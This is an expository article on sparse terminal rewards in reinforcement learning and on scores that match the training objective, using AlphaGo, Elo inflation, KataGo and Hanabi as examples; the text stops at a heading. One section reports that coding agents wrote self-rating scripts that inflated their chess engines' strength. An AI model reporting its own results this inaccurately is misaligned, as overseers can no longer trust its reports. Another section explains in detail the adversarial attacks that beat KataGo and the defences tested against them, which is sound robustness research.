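# Sparse terminal rewards and the overlap of training objectives with evaluation metrics

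## When the reward and the reported score are the same quantity

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to make higher rewards more likely. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots and, more recently, language models that work on mathematics and programming problems. In many of these tasks, the only reward comes at the end and records the outcome, such as a won game, a correct answer or a passed test. Developers tend to report how often the system achieves that same outcome as its score. The training objective (the quantity that training increases) is then nearly the same as the evaluation metric (the quantity that readers take as the system's performance), which prevents some mistakes but makes others harder to notice.

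In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned Go entirely by playing against copies of itself. Each complete game is an episode. The policy, which the program uses to choose moves, assigns a probability to each legal move in every position. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a reward that is zero throughout the game, even when the program captures stones or gains territory, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. Researchers call this kind of reward sparse and terminal. The grader, which determines whether the program won or lost, is a piece of code that applies the scoring rules. The return is the sum of all rewards in the episode, so in Go it equals the final reward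 of +1 or −1.

### From expected return to win rate

One game is weak evidence about a policy, so training aims at an average. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the general form:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

Here π is the policy, τ is the record of one episode (all its positions and moves) and G(τ) is that episode's return. E stands for the average over all the episodes that the policy would produce from a given distribution of starting positions. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over a sample of episodes is an unbiased estimate of it. In Go the return can only be +1 or −1, so if p is the probability of a win,

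J = p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, and therefore p = (J + 1)/2.

A policy that wins 75% of its games has J = 0.5, and one that wins 80% has J = 0.6. J rises whenever the win rate p rises, so the two rank any set of policies in the same order. A developer who trains on J and publishes p is therefore reporting the training objective on a different scale.

The identity holds only for games without draws. Go had none in AlphaGo Zero's matches, because White received 7.5 points for moving second and the half point rules out a tie. Chess allows draws, and AlphaZero, the successor that DeepMind trained on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, received −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) says that AlphaGo Zero optimises the probability of winning, while AlphaZero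 optimises the expected outcome. With draws, J is the win rate minus the loss rate, and (J + 1)/2 is the win rate plus half the draw rate, which is how chess tournaments count points.

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Its average reward was 0.28, and it took 64% of the points. An imaginary player with 64 wins and 36 losses would have earned the same average reward, but a table of win rates would make that player look more than twice as good.

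Discounting, the other complication, multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so an early win counts for more than a late one. If γ = 0.99 and a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a win at move 100 is worth 0.37 and a win at move 200 only 0.13. A policy that wins 60% of its games, all ending at move 200, then has a discounted J of about 0.027. A policy that wins 55%, all ending at move 100, has about 0.037, so discounted training would favour the weaker player. Knox and colleagues note that the usual view of tasks with a definite end calls for no discounting, yet nearly all the driving papers they reviewed discount anyway, because it helps deep neural networks learn. Discounting can therefore create a small gap between the training objective and the metric even when the stated reward matches the metric exactly.

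AlphaGo Zero trains on the win rate indirectly. Its neural network learns to predict the eventual winner of a game and the moves that a look-ahead search settles on after trying out continuations. Better predictions make the search stronger, and a stronger search supplies better moves to imitate. No single update optimizes J directly, but the final +1 or −1 is the only outside information used in training apart from the rules of the game.

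### Sparsity is not overlap

People often confuse two properties of a reward: sparsity, which describes when the reward arrives, and overlap, which describes whether its total over an episode agrees with the reported metric.

A dense reward, one that arrives at many steps, can overlap completely with the metric. In text adventure games, the player earns points for intermediate achievements as well as for finishing, and *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses those points both as a training signal and as the published score. The models also received auxiliary rewards in training, but the published score excludes these because the comparison models had no access to them. Sometimes a graded metric is more practical. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers a simulated humanoid that has to stand up. A sparse objective would be to reach a height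 of about 1.4 metres, but few agents manage it, and every other attempt counts as a failure, whether the figure got halfway up or never moved. Using the height reached as the objective lets a search algorithm make gradual improvements, and that height also measures performance on the task.

A terminal reward can differ from the evaluation metric. Suppose a Go program trained on +1 for a win and −1 for a loss enters a competition that ranks players by their margin of points. Nothing in its training favours a forty-point win over a half-point win. AlphaGo Zero had a much smaller mismatch, between two similar sets of scoring rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues scored the training games by Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a definite result even if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, and scored all tournament and evaluation games by Chinese rules.

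*SOLE-R1* (2026), a robotics paper, separates the reward from the reported score more fully. A model that takes video as input and reasons in language supplies the whole reward, while ground-truth signals from the environment determine whether an episode succeeded. Neither the robot's policy nor the reward model has access to those signals during training.

### The case for overlap

Much of the literature on reward design treats overlap between the reward and the evaluation metric as the goal. Knox and colleagues advise that the return from the true reward should, if possible, be equivalent to the main metric used to evaluate the trained policy. They warn against careless use of reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate behaviour that the designer expects to help. Shaping is tempting in driving because most of the value of a drive comes from arriving, and a learning algorithm struggles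 to work out which of thousands of small steering decisions deserve credit.

Of 19 surveyed publications on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 clearly used shaped rewards and another 2 arguably did, though the survey acknowledges that this classification is partly subjective when a paper never discusses shaping. The designers rewarded their programs for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These behaviours usually accompany good driving, but none of them is the goal itself. A penalty on lane changes, for example, penalises a car that moves over to keep clear of an erratic pedestrian. Under strong optimisation, a program may collect more and more of these extra rewards while its overall driving gets worse. A standard example is an agent that circles forever to collect a reward for progress and never reaches the goal.

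The mismatch also makes results harder to interpret. Knox and colleagues examined ten of the papers in detail, eight of which used shaped rewards. None of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward, and most compared their trained policies by metrics other than the return. If a car trained this way crashes often, a reader cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to optimise the reward or optimised a faulty reward well. The reward may well be at fault. Of the nine papers whose reward functions could be checked, seven gave a higher return to a drive that goes well and then crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking place. When the reward and the metric are the same, this ambiguity disappears, and a low score points to the learning rather than to a faulty proxy for the goal.

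Experienced designers also seem to make such errors. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small grid world. An agent has 200 steps, food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Participants chose a reward value for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. In 53% of cases, there were placements of food and water for which the best policy under the submitted reward was not the best under the metric.

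The usual cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best (1.0), being hungry and thirsty is worst (−1.0), and being hungry but not thirsty is mildly good (0.3). Under this reward, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink until time runs out. Participants could have used the metric itself as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% added shaping. The study is limited to one toy task and mostly student participants, and 83% of the rewards were valid when food and water lay in adjacent corners, so the 53% reflects the harder layouts. Still, setting four numbers ought to be about as easy as reward design gets.

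But a reward that matches the true metric is often sparse, and a program that never succeeds never receives it, which is why people shape rewards. The recent robotics paper *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) compares a method that derives its training objective from the task specification alone with three established algorithms. Those three train on dense rewards, which an iterative process with OpenAI's coding model Codex produced for each task. All four methods are scored on complete success at the task from 1,000 starting conditions kept out of training, so the shaping may help or hurt learning but does not count toward the score.

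The advice is to choose the metric first and then design the reward to match it. When researchers instead report whatever reward they have, the score changes meaning each time they adjust the reward. *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had this problem. Two of its five experiments changed the reward, which was also the metric, so the results were no longer comparable. It therefore used a separate success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reached the desired end state. Booth and colleagues raise the related worry that a reward hand-tuned to suit one algorithm gives that algorithm an unfair advantage when the same reward is used to compare it with others.

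Games avoid most of these troubles because their rules define success. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard form for documenting what a system optimises, and fill it in for MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero. Their entry lists the win rate, and the Elo rating that follows from it, as both the performance metric and the reward. Its description of the evaluation environment is one sentence: "For games, the simulator is reality so evaluation is matched to training." A simulated game of Go is a real game of Go, whereas a traffic simulator can differ from a road, so this is about the best case for overlap between reward and metric. The form also includes an item on how far the evaluations support conclusions about the deployed system, which Gilbert and colleagues left blank for MuZero, although the question has an answer even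 for games.

### Errors that remain when reward and metric agree

A reported score can mislead in four ways even when it is the same quantity as the reward. The developer may report the best of many noisy results, the grader may be wrong, the test conditions may differ from those the claim implies, or the opponents and tasks may be too similar to those used in training.

Noise is the easiest to quantify. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate p measured on n independent trials, each a success or a failure:

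SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.5, the score from a 400-game match has a standard error of √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. For a 30-question exam, the standard error is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a score of 50% gives an interval of about 45% to 55% for the match and 32% to 68% for the exam. The real-world robot trials in *SOLE-R1* typically use 10 episodes per evaluation, which gives a standard error of about 16 points at the same success rate.

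The formula assumes independent trials, and related questions break that assumption. On a set of school mathematics problems translated into many languages, Miller found that the correct standard error was nearly twice the naive one. Asking a model each question many times helps only in part, because it averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of which questions are on the exam. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, repetition removes at most two thirds of the variance. Removing that much would reduce the 30-question exam's standard error from 9 points to about 5.

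Selecting the best result turns this noise into bias. If ten versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 50%, their errors are independent, and the developer publishes the best of the ten results on a 30-question exam, the expected published score is about 64%. *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* reports the highest score over 20 rounds of training rather than the total, reasonably, because a program may peak late. AlphaGo Zero's training guarded against this problem. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if the new network won more than 55%, "to avoid selecting on noise alone". That threshold is two standard errors above an even result, so an equally strong challenger would pass it about once in fifty tries. The three-day training run had 700,000 steps and so about 700 comparisons, which would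 produce about fourteen replacements by chance if every challenger were only as strong as the current best. A chance replacement does little harm in training, but presenting a chance win as a published result would be an error.

A faulty grader does more damage, because the damage need not average out. Call a failure that the grader counts as a success a false positive, and let f be the share of failures that get through in this way. If the grader misses no real successes, the measured score is

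s = p + (1 − p) × f

If the true success rate p is 60% and 10% of failures fool the grader (f = 0.1), the score s is 64%. If training then changes which failures the system produces, so that half of them fool the grader, the score rises to 80% with no real improvement. Training on s pushes up p and f alike, and if the same grader produces the published figure, that figure rises with both. Scoring the system with a second, different grader is one way to distinguish a rise in p from a rise in f. Go's rules leave little room for counting a loss as a win, but AlphaGo Zero's training results contained some errors of the opposite kind. To save computation, the program resigned games that looked lost, including some it could have won. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues played out 10% of the self-play games to the end to measure how often this happened, and set the resignation threshold to keep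 the share of winnable games among those resigned below 5%.

Readers may take a score to mean more than the test conditions support. The claim that AlphaZero beat Stockfish rests on a particular match, played at one minute per move, with AlphaZero on a machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. Expert players objected that AlphaZero had an unfair advantage in computing power, as Gilbert and colleagues record in the MuZero entry. Using the same quantity as reward and metric can't settle that objection, because a win counts the same whatever the match conditions. Outside games, the gap between a score and what readers take it to mean can be wider. In another of Gilbert and colleagues' examples, a hypothetical traffic-control system earns a lower average reward on the real road than in simulation,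 because the simulated stretch of motorway was too short for stop-and-go waves to form.

The policy can also differ between training and test. AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves in each training game partly at random, to vary the positions, and spent about 0.4 seconds on a move. In the match against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, it had two hours on its clock. The change presumably made the program stronger, so the training games would understate its strength.

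A score can also reflect familiarity with the training conditions. J is an average over particular starting positions and, in a two-player game, particular opponents, though neither appears in the formula. According to *Sentiment Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, it is standard in reinforcement learning to report results on the training tasks themselves, on the assumption that the agent will meet the same environment later. If it doesn't, the score can be far too high. Programs that learned the training levels of the video game CoinRun, for example, did worse on new ones. Self-play is the extreme case of dependence on opponents, because the program plays both sides. One side's +1 is the other side's −1, so the average return is zero and the win rate is exactly 50% throughout training. The identity p = (J + 1)/2 still holds, but it can't be used to measure progress. Only games between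 different players can show improvement, and researchers usually summarize those games with an Elo rating, a number for playing strength whose differences predict win probabilities. The significance of a rating depends on which other players were included.

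## Go programs rated by games against themselves

DeepMind built several versions of its Go program and compared them largely by having them play each other. AlphaGo Fan beat the professional Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 consecutive online games against top professionals around the new year of 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none. AlphaGo Zero followed in October. Its best-known result, reported by Silver and colleagues, is a win over AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

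When a Go program plays against itself, the winner of each game is undisputed, but it is less clear what the results imply about how the program would do against other opponents. That depends on how the program learned and how its developers turned the results into a rating.

### How one result per game trains the program

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero repeat a cycle of playing and learning. Each uses a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, which Silver and colleagues write as

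(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The input s is a board position. The output p gives a probability for each possible move, and the output v estimates the game's final result z, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are uninformative.

To choose a move, the program searches through many continuations from the current position, favouring moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability under p, and that have led to positions with high forecasts. It then turns the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because they take into account what happens after each move. The program picks its moves from π for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine z.

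Every position in the finished game becomes a training example, with π as the target for p and z as the target for v. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts. If v was 0.6 in some position and the player to move went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, while after a win it is 0.16. If that player wins 80% of many similar positions, the forecast with the smallest average error is the mean result, 0.6. In this way, the result at the end of a game affects the evaluation of moves made a hundred turns earlier. The second term is smallest when p matches π, and the third, with a small weight c, keeps the parameters from growing too large. The updated network then plays the next round of games.

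AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate self-play games only if that network won more than 55% of its games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always generated its games with the latest parameters.

Every z is the result of a game the program played against itself, so v estimates how often the program would win from a position against an opponent that plays as it does. If a very different opponent could exploit a position, v may still stay high for it indefinitely, as long as no training game exposes the weakness.

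### From results to an Elo rating

Since self-play always gives a 50% win rate, developers measure progress with Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the model predicts that A scores

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has 200 more points than B, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and P is 1/1.32, or 76%. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 400 to 91%. In the other direction, a player who scores a share s against an opponent is ahead by

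D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. That gives an Elo difference of D = 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. The standard error is about 35 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1 to 140. AlphaZero was probably stronger, but 100 games are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

The same formula gives AlphaZero a 100-point lead over Stockfish in chess, where it never lost but drew 72 games. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, which gives it a lead of about 400 points. Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws tend to compress the scale in high-level chess, so a 100-point gap in chess is not the same achievement as a 100-point gap in Go.

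The formula gives no finite rating gap for AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result, because 1 − s is zero. A gap that large has to be estimated from games against intermediate opponents. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, the model puts A 400 points ahead of C and predicts that A will score 91% against C, even if they have never met. This prediction assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength, so that anyone who reliably beats B will also beat the players B beats. Much of what follows concerns cases where that assumption fails.

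### Three stones stronger

Go players have an older way to measure a gap in strength, which is the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. In May 2017, Andy Okun reported from the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen, China, on a talk by David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher. According to Silver's figures, AlphaGo Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give three to AlphaGo Fan, and AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

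Silver added that these handicaps do not necessarily convert directly into human ones. Professional players suggested that this is because AlphaGo tends to play slack moves when it is ahead, so a version that starts with three extra stones may give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up. The day before the talk, AlphaGo had let Ke Jie get within half a point.

If the professionals were right, the reward caused the misreading. The reward doesn't depend on the margin of victory, so a program loses no reward by giving back most of a three-stone lead. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) describes the same behaviour in AlphaGo and the programs modelled on it. When ahead, these programs choose inferior moves and often win narrowly, and they play handicap games badly.

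Rewarding the points margin instead of the win would make the program win less often. The search averages over possible outcomes, so a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. Morandin and colleagues kept the win as the target and had their program estimate the chance of winning under many bonus scores.

Silver's three-stone figure came from games between two related programs, both trained to ignore the margin of victory. Accounts of AlphaGo's history have since often repeated it without the caveat, saying only that Master was three stones stronger than the version that played Lee Sedol. Readers who know handicaps from human games will naturally read that on the human scale. Master's record against professionals is better evidence of its strength against people.

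### How selection inflates a rating

Ratings can also rise when strength doesn't. Suppose a developer uses AlphaGo Zero's gate and rates each promoted network by adding its lead in the promotion match to the previous network's rating. A candidate no stronger than the current best still passes about 2% of the time. Passing requires a 55% score, which is worth 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 Elo points, so each false promotion adds at least that much to the rating. A three-day run with no real progress would produce about fourteen false promotions, which would add about 490 points in total.

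Candidates that really are slightly better are also overrated. One with a true win rate of 52% is about 14 points stronger than the current network. It passes roughly one time in ten, and its measured gain is then at least 35 points. A candidate with a true win rate of 60% passes almost every time, so its average measured gain is close to its true gain. The inflation is therefore worst late in training, when most candidates are about as good as the network they challenge. Rating each promoted network only on a fresh match would remove this bias.

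The published AlphaZero curves do not have this fault. AlphaZero had no gate, and Silver and colleagues computed its ratings from evaluation games between different players at one second per move.

Leela Zero's ratings were more exposed to inflation because the project rated each network only against the previous best. The Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started this open-source program in 2017. It follows the AlphaGo Zero recipe, with volunteers' computers playing the millions of training games. Morandin and colleagues, who include Pascutto, acknowledge "some Elo inflation" but say that tests against a fixed set of other opponents, and against networks from further back, showed real gains in strength. They give no figures, so we know that the networks improved but not how much of the rating was real.

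The problem was worse in their own experiments on a 7-by-7 board. Each phase of training produced at least one network that solidly beat the previous best and replaced it, and this continued for as long as they ran the training, even after the style of play had stopped changing. When they matched networks that were not neighbours in the sequence, they found cycles of three or more in which each regularly beat the next, sometimes by very strong margins. Ratings based only on games between neighbours in such a cycle would rise forever. The wins were real rather than lucky, so more games between neighbours would not have revealed the problem.

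Morandin and colleagues first tried full round-robin tournaments, but these predicted match results little better. They then chose a fixed panel of 15 networks of varying strength. Each new network played 100 games against every member, and its score was a weighted sum of its 15 win rates. They think the cycles are mainly peculiar to the 7-by-7 board. The full-sized game also has a cycle, though finding it took a deliberate search.

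### Chess engines that rate themselves

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) shows how inaccurate home-made ratings can be, even when they come from games against outside opponents. Acher and Jézéquel had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages. The agents usually set up their own tests of playing strength without being told how. Most of these tests were matches against Stockfish, which can be weakened to a chosen Elo level. Acher and Jézéquel then played the engines that could compete against a fixed panel of five reference opponents, at a slower time control, and refined the weaker ratings with games between the engines.

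Acher and Jézéquel report that the agent designed its own rating scripts for 15 engines, and that 11 of the 15 scripts overestimated strength by 200 to 1,100 Elo points. Their engine-by-engine tables support a count of only seven, because four of the 15 engines lack one of the two ratings needed for a comparison, three were rated too low, and one was rated only 87 points too high. The tendency to overestimate is still clear. Of the 23 engines with both a self-reported and an external rating, 15 had self-reported ratings more than 200 points too high. The largest error was for an engine in assembly language, with a self-reported rating of 2,481 and an external rating of 1,403. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,403 would be expected to score about 0.2% against a player whose true rating was 2,481.

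The paper finds three causes. First, on the machine used, Stockfish set to a nominal 2,400 played at about 2,050, so engines got credit for beating a stronger opponent than they had faced. Second, the agents allowed only 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, which favoured their engines' shallow search. Third, the typical match had 10 to 30 games per opponent. Even when the score is level, 20 games leave a standard error of nearly 80 Elo points.

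Small samples alone would produce errors in both directions. To check whether the errors came from chance or from the method, Acher and Jézéquel reran the original tests of 11 engines unchanged, over 953 games. Nine engines were rated within 150 points of their original claims, but the new ratings were still on average 348 points above the external ones, as would be expected if the tests themselves were flawed. Two of the most accurate self-ratings came from engines that had played at least 100 games against Stockfish at each of several levels.

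The agents used the rating to decide whether a code change had helped and when to stop, then reported it as the engine's strength. The rating therefore both guided the work and measured its result, like a reward that is also an evaluation metric, although the study involved no reinforcement learning.

### An attack on KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a separate program, the adversary, whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass. The researchers could run copies of KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters, and KataGo stayed fixed throughout.

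The adversary was trained much like AlphaZero, with two changes. It played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from positions where it was its own turn to move. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, because its own network would have predicted the adversary's moves instead of KataGo's. Starting from random parameters kept the adversary from inheriting KataGo's style but meant that it would lose nearly every early game. To give it some wins to learn from, Wang and colleagues began with older, weaker KataGo networks and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose. They also gradually increased KataGo's search, measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

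The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It held one corner and left a few stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo then passed as if the game were over, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules that KataGo trained on, the stray stones count as alive, so KataGo got no points for the area around them and lost. Human players would normally agree that the stones were dead and remove them.

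That result reflects the grader as much as KataGo's play. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost every one of 1,000 games.

A new adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, found a weakness in the play itself. It leads KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones. It then surrounds the loop from outside and captures the whole group, which decides the game. KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate collapses late, often a single move before the capture, though a human player would see the danger much earlier.

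This cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

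The adversary is nonetheless a terrible Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its 97.3% score would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, but KataGo is far above every amateur who beats the adversary, so no single set of ratings can describe all three players.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself, without computer help during play. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a start that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Taken literally, the handicap scale would make Pelrine more than nine stones stronger than KataGo, which shows that handicaps can be a misleading measure of general strength.

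Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another AlphaZero-style program. Its search kept predicting the moves KataGo would play, but these opponents played different ones. The win rates are still surprisingly high for a player that loses to amateurs. People using the same idea did much better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have reproduced the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt, so the weakness is not an accident of one training run.

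### The average opponent and the worst one

A Go program's rating summarises its win rates against the opponents it happened to play, while its robustness depends on its lowest win rate against any possible opponent. The average and the lowest win rate can differ widely. If a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against one unusual opponent, and it meets that opponent once in a hundred games, its overall win rate is still 98%.

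Game theorists measure the worst case by exploitability, the extra reward that the best possible opponent could earn beyond the value of the game under perfect play. If both players take each colour equally often, that value is zero by symmetry. With the usual reward of ±1, an adversary that wins 97.3% of games earns an average of 2 × 0.973 − 1 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability under such conditions would be at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. The true figure could be higher because a better adversary might exist.

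There were decent reasons to expect a smaller number. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Wang and colleagues also cite an argument that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that a very strong player beats everyone weaker. And self-play in Go seems to be a form of adversarial training, because both sides are always trying to win.

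Practical self-play comes with weaker guarantees. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players keep adjusting to each other's latest habits, their strategies can cycle instead of settling. The paper adds two terms to the objective, one with weight α that rewards varied play and one with weight β that keeps each new policy close to the last. It proves that, for this game, the policies converge from a starting point near the solution if α(α + 2β) is greater than 1. With β = 1, they converge when α = 0.5, which gives a value of 1.25, but keep oscillating when α = 0.3, which gives 0.69.

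Ota and colleagues also point out that a program needs some exploration during training or it will overfit to its own policy. The reward can't fix this because it depends only on the games that are played. Every KataGo training win was scored correctly, but none tested how it would handle an opponent who built toward a cyclic capture.

### Defences

The missing games can be added to training. From December 2022, KataGo's official training started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

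Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more systematically in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was to use later official KataGo networks, which had received more than twice as much of this extra training. The second was a nine-round arms race in which a defender learned to beat the current attacker and the attacker then looked for a new way to win. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that local processing might explain why the program misjudges large loops.

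Each defended program lost heavily to at least one newly trained attacker:

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, no loop | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
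| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The mistake is even stranger because KataGo's network receives a direct input marking such forbidden moves.

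The arms race gave some protection. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096, but its training used less than 5% of the defender's training budget. The last attacker in the series used 26% of that budget and still won 42% of games at a very high level of search. The successive loops look alike to a human and are about equally easy to stop, but the defenders had to learn each variation almost separately.

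The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues trained the new program only on its own games. With heavy search, it reached roughly top human level and won two of three games against professionals. But at 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. They consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never need to explore the positions that matter. They have not shown this directly, and they leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or another architecture would do better.

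Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the weakness. The bottleneck is finding enough attacks. In the arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. The researchers propose faster ways of generating attackers, training against a varied population of opponents, and programs that keep learning while someone tries to exploit them.

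### Is KataGo still superhuman?

KataGo is strong in ordinary play, despite its vulnerability to the attack. Even without search, its network is competitive with top professionals. With search, an early version beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Many professionals have used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness before their adversaries did. An Elo rating based on ordinary games is a sound predictor of results in further games of the same kind.

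The fault does not seem to come from rewarding something other than winning, either. Wang and colleagues describe KataGo's value output as learning to predict who wins the self-play game, as AlphaZero's does. The network also learns to predict other things, such as the opponent's next move and who will own each point of the board, but these outputs speed up training and do not choose moves. They depart slightly from training on the result alone, but they don't change the goal. Rewarding points as well would hardly have discouraged the blunder more, because losing a huge group loses the game as well as many points.

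The population of opponents has changed since the attack. Before 2022, practically no opponent knew the cyclic attack, so leaving such players out of the average made no difference. Now a strong amateur can learn it from published game records. The same KataGo network, with the same parameters and past results, is likely to win less often against people who have studied those records.

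## Hanabi: high scores with copies of itself, lower scores with other partners

KataGo has lost games to opponents trying to exploit its blunders. In a cooperative game, a program trained with copies of itself can fail even with a partner who is trying to help. The standard example is Hanabi, a card game in which two to five players play as one team.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to play each colour in ascending order. Players can see their teammates' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out every card of a chosen colour or number in a teammate's hand. The team loses one of its three lives whenever someone plays a card out of order. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25, but it falls to zero if the team loses all its lives. Some shuffles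 make 25 impossible, so even perfect play would average slightly less than 25.

Each correct card earns the team one point, as Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, explain, so the reward arrives throughout the game and is not sparse. It still overlaps with the metric, because the points add up to the final score and researchers report the average final score. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the overlap as a definition:

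SP(π) = J(π)

SP is the self-play score, J is still the expected return, and π now stands for the policies of the whole team. Since all the players share one score, the obvious way to train is to have one program play every seat. By 2019, this approach had produced teams that averaged 24.61 points.

### The lever game

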